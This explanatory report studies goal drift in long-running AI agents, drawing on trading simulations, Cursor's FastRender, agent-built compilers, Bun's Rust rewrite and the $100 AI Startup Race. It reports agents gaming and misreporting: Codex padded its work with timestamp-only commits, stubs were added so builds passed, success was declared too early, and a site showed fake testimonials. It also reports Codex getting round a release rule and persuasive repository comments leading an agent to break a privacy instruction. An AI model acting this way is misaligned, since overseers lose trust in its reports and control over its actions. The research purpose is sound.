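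The agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages pressed them to protect the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted, but all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for 10 steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The system prompt still told the model to maximise profit, but the history showed an agent buying green stocks and explaining why. In a variant of the test, GPT-4o mini had failed to switch back from a temporary green goal, and the newer models had to switch back themselves.

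The researchers also tested whether a model's own record could mislead it. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions, but didn't mention the change in the conversation.

| Model | Takes over after 30 steps of pressure | Takes over after a 32-step temporary goal | Own record, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Returns to the goal | Switches |
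| GPT-5 mini | Returns to the goal | Some drift remains | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Sees the goal but falls short | Some drift remains | Usually switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Sees the goal but falls short | Some drift remains | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Some drift | Some drift remains | Fails to switch |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopts the drift | Some drift remains | Switches |
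| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Some drift remains | Fails to switch |

When the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the new prompt, it wrote that it had "been doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and planned to sell everything, while the standard version kept buying oil companies.

How often a model followed its system prompt didn't predict these results well. In a separate test where a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the easiest to mislead with a drifted record.

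Some of the remaining drift may have been confusion. After the temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B named two holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". The researchers count this as drift because the prompt included an instruction to use all funds, including money already invested. When they removed that instruction in the pressure test, the other models changed little, but GPT-5 mini no longer returned fully to its goal, so part of its apparent inherited drift came from an unclear instruction.

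The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, where agents had to put insured patients first in a hospital's emergency queue. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and the histories may have been shorter.

The trading results show that a history of drift can mislead a model that keeps to its goal when it starts fresh. How often this would happen is unclear, because all the takeovers under pressure started from the same record. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.1's results suggest the weakness may be fixable.

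### Could a repository act like a drifted record?

Both studies used trading tasks, so applying their results to product building is an inference. By the fourth week, a new session on the salon's app would start with dozens of commits that add pages, notes that explain why the second gallery matters, and a list of similar ideas. A model that tends to continue existing patterns would probably propose another page. This could happen even if the agent that wrote the notes wasn't a weaker model, since some models in *Inherited Goal Drift* also stuck to their own past behaviour after the goal had changed.

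The effect may be weaker for a coding agent. In the trading tests, the old decisions appeared as the model's own earlier messages, while a coding agent reads notes and commits as files. It may open only a few of them, or treat them as someone else's work. In the takeover test under pressure, the model also kept receiving arguments for the wrong goal, whereas a folder full of gallery pages contains no arguments against fixing bookings.

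Saebo and colleagues show that text in a repository can lead an agent to break an instruction. They put the instruction in AGENTS.md, a file that the harness copied into the system prompt, so the agent could see it throughout. In one experiment, the instruction was to export user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini never broke it in a plain repository, but broke it almost every time when the researchers added code comments in favour of privacy. However, they had written the comments to be persuasive and made some look like legal notices. The comments worked mainly when they favoured security or privacy, which the models already seemed to value. The researchers don't know whether agents would drift in the same way between aims such as readability and speed, and a choice between bookings and galleries is more like that case.

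Drift could also pass through the code. SlopCodeBench withheld the earlier conversation from its agents, so the decay there must have come through the code they inherited and the choices made in each session. Similarly, a new agent with no notes might see the website's eighty pages and conclude that the salon wants a large site. Deleting the notes would stop drift that passes through them, but not drift that passes through the code.

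The trading simulation offers some evidence that drift carries over more through the agent's record of its past actions than through the work it inherits. Arike and colleagues emptied the agents' context after the first phase but kept the portfolio and the system message. The agents then bought almost entirely the right stocks, and drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase. An inherited codebase might have more influence than a portfolio, because it contains far more hints about what its makers wanted than a short list of holdings does.

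### Where the 2026 studies disagree

Bai and colleagues found almost no drift in agents that built browser games for hours, even though the harness had compacted their contexts several times. They checked whether each action still served the game, while Chen tested side rules that the current task didn't need, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A summary written to help an agent continue its task will almost certainly mention the task, so the main goal is probably the last thing to disappear.

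The few real violations in the game study fit this explanation because they concerned how the agents were supposed to work. For example, some agents started coding when they had been asked only for a plan. Excluding such violations raises Kimi K3's score for staying on task from 96.1% to 99.3%. But compaction may not have caused them, because on the largest games Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter, when there was the least to summarise.

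This would mean the salon's agent seldom forgets that it's building a booking app but may well forget to keep the app small.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of conversation length. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread too thin. Chen found no violations in an uncompacted history, but it was only 5,900 tokens long, far too short to settle the question for a run of several weeks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that breakdowns in a simulated vending-machine business were not clearly linked to the context window filling up. In those breakdowns, agents lost track of the business, which isn't necessarily goal drift.

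Removing an agent's written record can also do harm. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports that an agent without its store of commitments abandoned its own plan at almost every step. The agents in that study completed none of their tasks, so the study provides little evidence about useful work. Notes can cause drift, but an agent also needs them to finish anything that takes longer than one session.

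### Same code, different histories

Someone could test whether the salon's agent has drifted or is still following a vague goal by copying the app from week four and starting two groups of new sessions. Every session gets the same model, code and original instruction, and has to choose the next task. Only one group gets the notes and to-do list. The model's choices can vary from run to run, so each group needs perhaps twenty sessions.

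| Without notes | With week-four notes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings first | New pages first | The notes carry the drift |
| New pages first | New pages first | The goal is vague, or the code suggests more pages |
| Bookings first | Bookings first | The notes don't carry the drift, which may have arisen within a long session |

Explaining the second result requires one more comparison, in which new sessions get the code from the first week and no notes. If they still choose pages, the original goal was probably too vague. If they choose bookings, the larger codebase led the earlier sessions to choose pages. Every session should be scored on what the agent chooses, not on whether it succeeds, so that lack of skill doesn't affect the result.

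The comparison is flawed because notes contain facts as well as priorities. Suppose the notes record that five attempts to fix double bookings failed. An agent that reads this may sensibly choose something else, while an agent without notes tries a sixth time because it doesn't know about the first five. A third group should therefore get notes with the same facts but no ranking, recommendations or praise for earlier pages. If this group chooses to work on bookings and the group with the full notes chooses pages, the priorities in the notes caused the difference.

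Arike and colleagues ran a trading version of this test when they emptied the context and kept the portfolio. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses a similar design for code, in which an agent takes over an interrupted task with the repository alone, with structured notes, or with the full record of its predecessor's work. The study examines how much effort the new agent spends rediscovering what the old one knew. It doesn't test whether priorities drift, because the task is fixed in advance.

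Its structured notes would suit such a test, though. They list the changed files, the latest test result, the earlier agent's understanding of the problem, and a recommended next action. An experimenter could give two groups of agents the same salon app and notes that differ only in the recommendation, with "fix double bookings" for one group and "build the second gallery" for the other. If the agents usually followed the recommendation they got, one line in a handover note would be enough to redirect the next session.

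## How dividing the work among many agents changes drift

In a team of agents, one agent assigns work to the others and restates the goal each time, which creates more chances to distort it. But most of the agents work only briefly on one task, so they have little time to drift.

The best-documented example is FastRender, an experimental web browser that agents built at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin described the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. A month later, he explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* how he had arrived at the design.

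### Twenty equal agents and one shared file

Lin began with a single agent, which lost track of the work and kept announcing success far too early. His first team had no leader. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Only one agent at a time could lock the file and change it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, which slowed twenty agents to the output of two or three.

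Lin then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's entry if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the hard problems or for making the whole browser work, and Lin says the work went on for long periods without progress.

He blames the lack of hierarchy, and the salon's app shows how that could happen. An agent that repairs double bookings has to change code that the calendar, reminders and cancellations all use, so its changes will often conflict with other agents' work. Adding a gallery page affects almost no other code. If all twenty agents try to avoid conflicts, the booking fault can stay on the list even though they can all see it.

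This may not be goal drift, because the design may have encouraged caution from the start. Lin doesn't report whether the agents chose harder tasks at first.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Next, Lin gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, and an executor gave tasks to workers to make sure it was carried out. A judge then decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until the slowest worker finished, and agents that went in the wrong direction sometimes couldn't correct course until the next round.

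In the third design, the executor also did the planning and could change the plan at any time. Lin removed the judge because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. To limit drift, he had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and he used their standing instructions to remind them to stay aligned. But the executor began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin thinks this happened because the executor had too many jobs at once.

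In the final design, a root planner holds all the user's instructions and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. A worker takes one task, with no information about the wider project, then sends a handover note to the planner that requested the task.

| Design | Who holds the whole goal | How drift could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Every agent, but none is responsible for it | Agents choose work that avoids conflict |
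| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner, then the executor | The plan omits something, or the judge accepts a false claim of success |
| Continuous executor | The executor | Other duties and a long record crowd out the goal |
| Root planner, subplanners and workers | The root planner | A subplanner keeps extending its own part, or a handover hides a fault |

Lin observed the conflict avoidance and the overloaded executor. The other routes are inferences from the designs.

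Suppose the salon's root planner gives bookings to one subplanner and the gallery to another. The gallery's subplanner is responsible only for the gallery, so it keeps finding ways to improve it, and its workers carry out each task as assigned. Only the root planner can decide that the gallery is good enough. It may decide badly if the booking team reports in a handover that double bookings are fixed when only the worker's own test has passed. A judge could make the same mistake, or could compare the app with a plan that already omits the owner's wish to keep it small.

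A hierarchy can also protect the goal. A worker two levels below the root planner is only two restatements from the original instructions, even if the run lasts a week. If each restatement again has a 90% chance of keeping a requirement, the requirement has an 81% chance of reaching the worker, compared with a 12% chance of surviving twenty summaries in a row. But this works only if the root planner still has the original instructions, and Lin's agents summarised their own histories when they ran out of space.

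### A thousand commits an hour

The browser system ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. It peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but the average was probably much lower. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) puts the project's total at nearly 30,000 commits, which is under 180 an hour even if all of them came from that one week.

Once a run had started, people could stop the agents but not redirect them. But Lin changed the instructions between runs when he didn't like the results, so the project's priorities did get some review.

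In January, Lin wrote that a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In February, he wrote that he had removed the judge before reaching the final design, so it's unclear whether the week-long run had one.

He had also removed two checks on the code. One required every commit to be free of errors, so a single typo could hold up hundreds of workers, many of which rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. The other was an "integrator" agent that was supposed to control quality and resolve conflicts but became a bottleneck. Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant" without these checks, but he gives no figure.

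A product can be broken almost all the time even if the error rate stays constant. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 5% of them break the build, and each break lasts six minutes. That makes 50 breaks an hour, with an average of five present at any moment. If breaks occur independently, the build works less than 1% of the time (e⁻⁵). If only 1% of commits break the build, it works about 37% of the time. Lin's solution is to have an agent take regular snapshots of the code and repair them before release.

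### Did the browser work?

Two days after Lin's first post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that FastRender wouldn't compile. The build stopped with 34 errors, and the developer found no commit that compiled cleanly among the last 100 checked. An earlier version may have worked, since the agents would have made 100 commits in six minutes at their peak rate, but Cursor had published the code without a working version that others could build.

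Cursor then added build instructions. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser, which he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign. His own blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times.

In a demonstration a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while its engine was unfinished.

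The browser also borrowed more existing code than Cursor's chief executive had implied when he called its rendering engine "from-scratch". A forum commenter, nindalf, found that it used rquickjs, which gives programs access to an existing JavaScript engine, and html5ever and cssparser, which nindalf linked to the existing browser engine Servo. The agents had also imported and modified Taffy, a library that handles two common kinds of page layout. But nindalf went too far in concluding that FastRender was just Servo with extra steps, since the faults Willison saw convinced him that it wasn't simply a wrapper around an existing engine.

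The agents had chosen almost all of these libraries themselves, and Lin says he never specified which parts they had to write. One agent apparently brought in the JavaScript engine as a stopgap because it knew others were still building their own. Lin fixed the problem in a later run by listing the libraries that agents mustn't use. The problem therefore seems to have come from a poorly specified goal rather than from goal drift.

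The same is true of some of the agents' priorities. Lin had told them to implement web specifications, and they spent time on obscure features, much as Schillace's agent worked on file properties instead of the ruler. Lin also blames his own specification for a first version that was unfit to grow into a full browser.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The company estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. It sells the software that produced these scores, and it didn't test how well the browser displayed pages. Lin reports that in a later run, agents split the program into many self-contained packages. This badly broke the code at first, but the agents got it working again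 within days. So the agents could carry out a large redesign, at least in a run with new instructions.

After criticising FastRender, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build a simpler browser. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, reports that it displays web pages with 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust libraries, compared with about 1.6 million lines for FastRender. The two browsers may not have the same abilities, and a person steered the work on the smaller one throughout. Still, the comparison shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of progress.

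### Why fresh starts help

Lin wrote in January that Cursor still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision" with the work divided between planners and workers. He also found GPT-5.2 better at staying focused than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He didn't define or measure drift, so these are an engineer's impressions.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) provide firmer evidence in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They had agents rebuild existing programs. After an agent had worked alone for 8 to 12 hours, they either let it resume the same conversation or replaced it with a series of fresh three-hour sessions on the same code. Across three programs and two models, fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons but ended clearly higher in only one.

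In that case, the program displayed differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour checking only the colouring of code, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed only the same tests. The fresh agents read the same notes, but also read the manual and checked many other features, and they passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A long conversation may keep an agent on a narrow task even when its notes alone would not.

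A single agent can get much of this benefit. When Lyu and colleagues let an agent delegate work to others on randomly chosen tasks, it passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, one agent did as well or better. Teams gained more on hard tasks, but this advantage fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers decided in advance what the agents would build, so the results don't show whether a team would choose better priorities.

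### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a team that looked much like Cursor's failed first attempt. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in loops like Huntley's, with no planner. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small lock file, and usually chose the "next most obvious" problem.

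The team nevertheless produced a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. It passed about 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

One likely reason is that the agents had a long list of failing tests. Each agent could pick a different one, and a hard problem stayed on the list until an agent solved it. The locks were also better designed than Cursor's, since each covered one task instead of the whole list. The model was also newer, so the tests may not fully explain the result.

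The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel was one huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an *oracle*, an independent source of correct answers.

Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files, and one of them exposes a fault in the new compiler. The harness compiles 900 files with GCC and 100 with the new compiler. If the kernel fails, that file is among the 100. The harness then compiles half of those 100 with GCC instead. If the kernel now works, the file is in that half; if not, it is in the other half. After seven rounds, only one file remains. Because the harness chooses files at random, different agents find different bugs and can work at the same time.

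In practice, the search was sometimes harder, because some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both. But the oracle showed whether the compiler worked, and it also split one large job into separate faults that agents could fix without deciding what mattered most.

An oracle helps only with the cases that someone tests. Zhao and colleagues later found that this compiler often accepted invalid programs. GCC could have exposed that weakness, but the harness used it only to compile a working kernel.

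The final compiler also depended on GCC. The agents couldn't get their compiler to produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. In his demonstration, Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions were still faulty.

Near the end, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added a stricter check, but the problem returned when he tried to remove the remaining limitations. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to prevent them, though he didn't review each decision. He also assigned agents to remove duplicate code and criticise the design, so he made some of the maintenance decisions that an unattended agent would have to make for itself.

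A later project had less trouble with new work breaking old work, at least on a small set of programs. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a hierarchy of agents build another C compiler. Each agent's parent agent had to approve its changes, so no single integrator had to handle all the work. Of a fixed set of 100 test programs, 61 passed before repairs and 93 passed after them, and all 93 still passed after a later revision. The other seven timed out, as they also did with the established compiler Clang.

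The project took 1,019 sessions and cost about $44 in model use. That price isn't comparable with Carlini's, because the two teams used different models and ran their compilers on different tests. People also chose the outside tests and set milestones for the agents.

### Bun's move to Rust

The clearest commercial success was a rewrite of a finished product, Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that up to 64 copies of Claude moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

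Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5. But his success has some independent support. In July, Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code now uses the Rust version.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, one agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these errors next, then through failing tests. Bun's existing suite had around 60,000 tests with over a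 million assertions, and it could test the Rust version because the tests were written in another language.

Few of these agents had to decide what Bun should do, but they could still pursue a proxy goal. When Sumner told them to get every part to compile, they put stubs in place of functions that had errors. He then changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The agents stopped adding stubs within a few hours. Without his intervention, Bun's tests would probably have caught many of the stubs, but only later.

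The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, all of which Sumner says his team has fixed. In one case, an agent temporarily used 64 in place of 2,048 and left a note to correct it in a later phase, but no agent did. The smaller value cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, so the project did not run unattended.

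### What the successful projects share

The compilers and Bun had a fixed target and an outside standard. The agents had to make many technical decisions, but few about what users needed.

| Project | What determined the next task | Outside standard | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | The planners' reading of the instructions | Web specifications and reference images | Changed the instructions between runs |
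| Carlini's compiler | Failing tests, then programs that wouldn't compile | Test suites and GCC | Wrote tests and assigned roles |
| Huang and colleagues' compiler | Managing agents, within set milestones | Test suites and Clang | Set the milestones |
| Bun's move to Rust | Existing files, compiler errors and failing tests | The original program and its tests | Monitored and corrected the agents |

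Cursor's browser also had outside standards, but a web specification describes how a feature should work, not which features to work on first. The Linux kernel largely settled both questions for Carlini's agents, because they could ignore rare features that neither the kernel nor the other tests required.

Cursor's other experiments fit this pattern. Both began with a working program, so the agents had something to compare their changes with. In one, agents moved part of Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another over three weeks. The result passed early checks but still needed careful review. In the other, a long-running agent made a video renderer 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code.

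Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also reports in *Introducing Kitesurf* that its AI-assisted browser project didn't work well until the team gave the AI a solid plan and a detailed definition of success. The team then used Web Platform Tests, a large public test suite for browsers, to guide further work. The agent could ask people questions, so this wasn't a fully unattended run either.

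An oracle may not help if agents rarely consult it. Lyu and colleagues gave their agents a working copy of each program to rebuild, without its source code. On hard tasks, adding one sentence that told GPT-5.6 Sol to study this copy first raised its average score by 6.7 points, though the median gain was only 1.3. The sentence made little difference with the two newer models, one of which, GPT-6.1 Sol, already checked its work for longer without it.

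These comparisons can't show how much of the success came from a fixed target. The projects used different models and ran at different times, starting with Cursor's browser in late 2025. Their model costs ranged from about $44 for Huang and colleagues' compiler to several million dollars for the browser, according to a rough estimate that Software Improvement Group cites. Supervision also varied, from Cursor's week without intervention to Sumner's daily monitoring. People also tend to attempt projects like these when good tests already exist, and failed attempts are less likely to become public.

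A fairer test would have several teams of agents build the same product with the same model, budget and supervision. Some teams would get an oracle, some a list of tasks in order of importance, some both, and some neither. If teams with only the oracle built working features that nobody needed, the ordered list would be the more important protection against poor priorities. To test for drift as well, the experimenters would have to record whether each team's choices changed during the run.

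Even a good oracle would help the salon's agent with only part of its job. If the salon already had a booking system, the agent could use it to check that the new app accepted and refused the same appointments. But the agent couldn't learn from the old system whether clients wanted a gallery.

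## What agents do when they run a product business for weeks

A compiler team can compare its work with an existing compiler, but an agent that runs a business has to find out what people will pay for. The closest public test of this is the $100 AI Startup Race, a twelve-week contest that began on 20 April 2026. Vermeulen, who runs the race, writes in *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results* that seven coding agents each got $100, an empty repository and the same brief, which was to choose a niche, build an online software business, get customers and make money.

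The agents chose their own products and wrote all the code. A person did only what the agents couldn't, such as buying a domain name or opening a payment account. Vermeulen's *What Breaks When You Let AI Agents Run Unsupervised for 4 Days* puts the limit on this help at one hour per agent per week. A harness started the sessions on a schedule, and the agents kept notes on their progress, their main decisions and the idea behind the business.

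After a week, the agents had made 1,027 commits and no money.

| Agent | Product | Commits | Pages | Blog posts | Own domain | Working payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | PricePulse, a price tracker for online software | 156 | 60 | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | NoticeKit, for privacy notices | 183 | 35 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | LocalLeads, search pages for local businesses | 182 | 444 | 412 | No | No |
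| Kimi | SchemaLens, a tool that compares database designs | 152 | 63 | 35 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Spyglass, reports on competitors | 187 | 64 | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Xiaomi | APIpulse, for developers | 134 | 76 | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| GLM | FounderMath, calculators for founders | 33 | 22 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 1,027 | 764 | 591 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

DeepSeek's row covers only three days because its agent started over from scratch on the fourth. All seven agents built their sites from plain HTML files, so adding a page meant adding a file.

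### Gemini's 412 blog posts

Gemini wrote 70% of all blog posts in the race. Its early posts were all variations on local search advice for different industries, and in one it argued that AI-generated content fails local businesses. Its to-do list included a payment system and customer accounts. Vermeulen (2026) says that Gemini read the list, acknowledged the priorities and then wrote more posts.

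Gemini favoured blog posts from the start, and its choices didn't change much over time, so the timing doesn't fit a drift towards something easy to count. *AI Startup Race Day1 Recap* already lists 104 posts after ten sessions, or about ten per session. By the fourth day the agent had 235 posts after 27 sessions, having added about eight per session since the first day.

Gemini also had a practical reason to write blog posts, which were among the few things it could finish without help. It needed a database and payment credentials that only a person could supply, but it wrote its requests in the file meant for the person's replies, so nobody answered them.

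That explains only part of its behaviour, because Gemini could still have worked on its customer dashboard or the tool meant to find leads. When it finally found the right file, it asked the person three times to choose its database design. It then asked for PayPal credentials, although it had no domain and no payment page. Gemini seems to have lacked the judgement to work out what a business needs first.

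The posts eventually interfered with the agent's work. *AI Startup race* (2026) reports that by the fifth day Gemini was making no commits, because loading its own files used up its daily token allowance.

### A site nobody could open and a forgotten product

DeepSeek's agent worked for 24 sessions on a site that returned a "not found" error for every page. The hosting service had reported a successful build, and the agent never opened the site to check. It kept improving a checkout page that couldn't take money because the agent had never asked for the payment keys.

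The agent made things worse by listing the keys it needed in a file called DEPLOY-STATUS.md. The harness's instructions required every agent to treat a file with this name as a sign that its site was broken, and to fix the site before doing anything else. So the agent began each session by trying to repair the site. The site was in fact broken, but for an unrelated reason: a faulty routing file sent visitors nowhere. Vermeulen overlooks this fault and calls the problem non-existent. The agent had the right priority by accident but couldn't find the fault, so it failed here through lack of skill.

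On the fourth day, Vermeulen had the harness test whether each home page loaded as well as whether the build succeeded, and this revealed the problem.

Kimi's agent lost track of a product it had built. On the first day it made a working log analysis tool called LogDrop, but put all the files in a subfolder. The harness checked for progress notes only in the main folder, so the next session started without any. The agent concluded that the race had just begun, came up with a different business and built that instead. By the fourth day it still hadn't noticed LogDrop.

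Kimi kept its goal, since both of its products were attempts to build a software business. It did lose its record of what it had done, but this may not have hurt it much, because its second product, SchemaLens, was leading the race after two weeks.

### Claude and Xiaomi prepare to launch

By the end of the first week, Claude had a live site with working payments. It then wrote a launch checklist, checked its systems several times and declared itself "100% LAUNCH-READY". In a status report, it said it was waiting for a person to carry out the launch on Monday morning.

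Vermeulen says this happened because Claude's training taught it to defer to people. The race offers little support for that explanation, since Xiaomi's agent, which used a different model, got into a similar loop a week later. Claude may also have had a good reason to wait. By the fourth day it had used 55 of its 60 minutes of human help, and it needed a person to make the launch posts on other sites. The race had begun on a Monday, so its allowance may have renewed the next Monday.

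Claude's loop continued, though, and *AI Startup race* reports that Claude spent 20 sessions confirming that its systems were stable. This is the best candidate for goal drift in the race, because Claude's behaviour changed while its instruction to get customers stayed the same. On the first day, it was one of the quickest to put a working product online, but by this point it mostly checked work it had already finished.

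The agent's notes may have kept the loop going. Every agent added to its progress log after each session and read the whole log before the next. By the ninth day, Claude's log had grown to 275 kilobytes and Codex's to 645. *AI Startup race* reports that the remedy was a new instruction in every prompt to keep only the last three days in detail and reduce each older day to a line or two.

| | Progress log before | After 24 hours |
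|---|---|---|
| Codex | 645 KB | 5 KB |
| Kimi | 388 KB | 11 KB |
| Claude | 275 KB | 49 KB |
| All agents | 2 MB | 124 KB |

Claude then filed a request for help and built 15 new pages in two sessions. According to the post, thousands of lines of past work had led the agents to see themselves as busy, while a four-line summary made it obvious that the product had no users. This fits the trading experiments in which models kept following the patterns in their own long records.

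But the agents got another new instruction at about the same time. *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results* reports that from the ninth day every prompt included "You are the CEO/CTO/CMO" and a reminder that ten weeks were left. Either change could have ended Claude's loop. To find out which one did, someone could have run one copy of the agent with the shorter notes and the old prompt, and another with the full notes and the new prompt. It is also unclear whether Claude had returned to its goal, since its first visible output was more pages.

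Xiaomi's agent completed all 100 tasks on its own list in the first week. In the second, it described each of 14 consecutive sessions as a final audit or a check that the site was ready to launch. It corrected the same outdated count of blog posts three times. The week 2 report describes this as perfectionism that kept the agent from releasing its product. However, the report came out on 4 May, and the agent had planned to launch on 5 May on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products. Some of the delay was therefore spent waiting for that date. Starting a new session every few hours doesn't help when the agent's next useful step is four days away.

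### Codex's 490 timestamps

By the end of the second week, 490 of Codex's 557 commits had only updated the time. These commits made Codex appear to be working while it waited. In a typical session, it checked an empty inbox, changed "20:11 UTC" to "20:12 UTC" in ten status files and committed the result.

If those 557 commits cover the whole race, as they seem to, only 67 of them weren't timestamps. Codex made 183 commits in the first week, so at least 116 of those must have been timestamps. Vermeulen had listed all 183 among the first week's results without noticing this.

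The agent ran on two models. GPT-5.4 built real features, while the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini produced the timestamps. This suggests that the weaker model was the cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The scheduled sessions may also have come when there was nothing to do, and GPT-5.4 might have produced timestamps too if its inbox had been empty.

Codex also checked its product more carefully than the other agents did. After changing its pages, it took screenshots of them at phone and desktop sizes without being told to. It got into the habit of releasing each change immediately because it mistook a line of background in the prompt for an instruction. The line explained that the site updated whenever someone sent code to the repository. Codex used 26 of the 100 daily releases that all seven agents shared.

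Vermeulen then told the agents not to send code to the repository themselves. Codex followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose by releasing its site through a different command. Vermeulen still let it continue, thinking that Codex had the most polished product in the race after four days because it could see each change on the live site.

### The standings after two weeks

The standings of 4 May ranked Kimi first, followed by DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Claude, Codex, GLM and Gemini. This ranking is an overall judgement, and revenue played no part in it because none of the seven products had earned anything yet. It covers only two of the twelve weeks, so it can't show whether any agent eventually built a business.

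After the new prompt, Kimi, DeepSeek, Claude and Xiaomi turned to finding users, but Codex, GLM and Gemini didn't. Gemini's repository had grown to 21,799 files, including 761 compiled files that programmers normally leave out, and its product still had no domain.

Kimi's agent had asked for a post on a Reddit forum about databases, and the post drew four technical questions. The agent changed the product in response to each one. For example, it made SchemaLens recognise when someone had renamed part of a database, and it added a page explaining how SchemaLens worked. No other agent was working from real users' comments.

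The week 2 report concludes that user feedback is the strongest signal an agent can get. Kimi's response makes this plausible, but Kimi may have been better than the other agents at several things, including asking for the post. A question on a forum also doesn't show that anyone will pay. If the agent treats every question as a feature request, comments could become another reason to add features.

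By then, Claude had expanded its site to 191 pages, and the site displayed fake testimonials. An agent can use fake testimonials to make a product look successful even if it has no customers. It is unclear from the report whether Claude invented them for this purpose or wrote them as sample text and forgot to replace them.

### Which conclusions hold up

According to Vermeulen, asking for help early was the clearest predictor of success in the first week. Claude, Codex and GLM asked right away, and all three soon had a domain and working payments. But agents could get a domain only by asking a person to buy one, so the rules of the race explain much of this pattern. Kimi also asked on the first day but had no payments a week later. Early requests produced no sales for any of the agents.

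DeepSeek and Gemini both kept working around a missing credential instead of reporting it properly. Vermeulen suggests that an unattended harness could check for this by comparing the obstacles in an agent's notes with the requests it has filed.

The first week's report also concludes that the model matters more than the tool or the prompt, while the second week's concludes that the prompt matters more than the model. The race doesn't establish either conclusion. The evidence for the model is DeepSeek's recovery. Its old agent produced a broken site in four days, while the new one produced 64 pages, a database and a working payment system in three. (A shorter summary, *AI Startup Race Week 1*, gives 36 pages.) But the agent had also switched coding tools, from Aider to OpenCode, and started with an empty repository, although Vermeulen says that only the model had changed. Aider had contributed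 to the earlier failure by turning some of the old model's output into file names.

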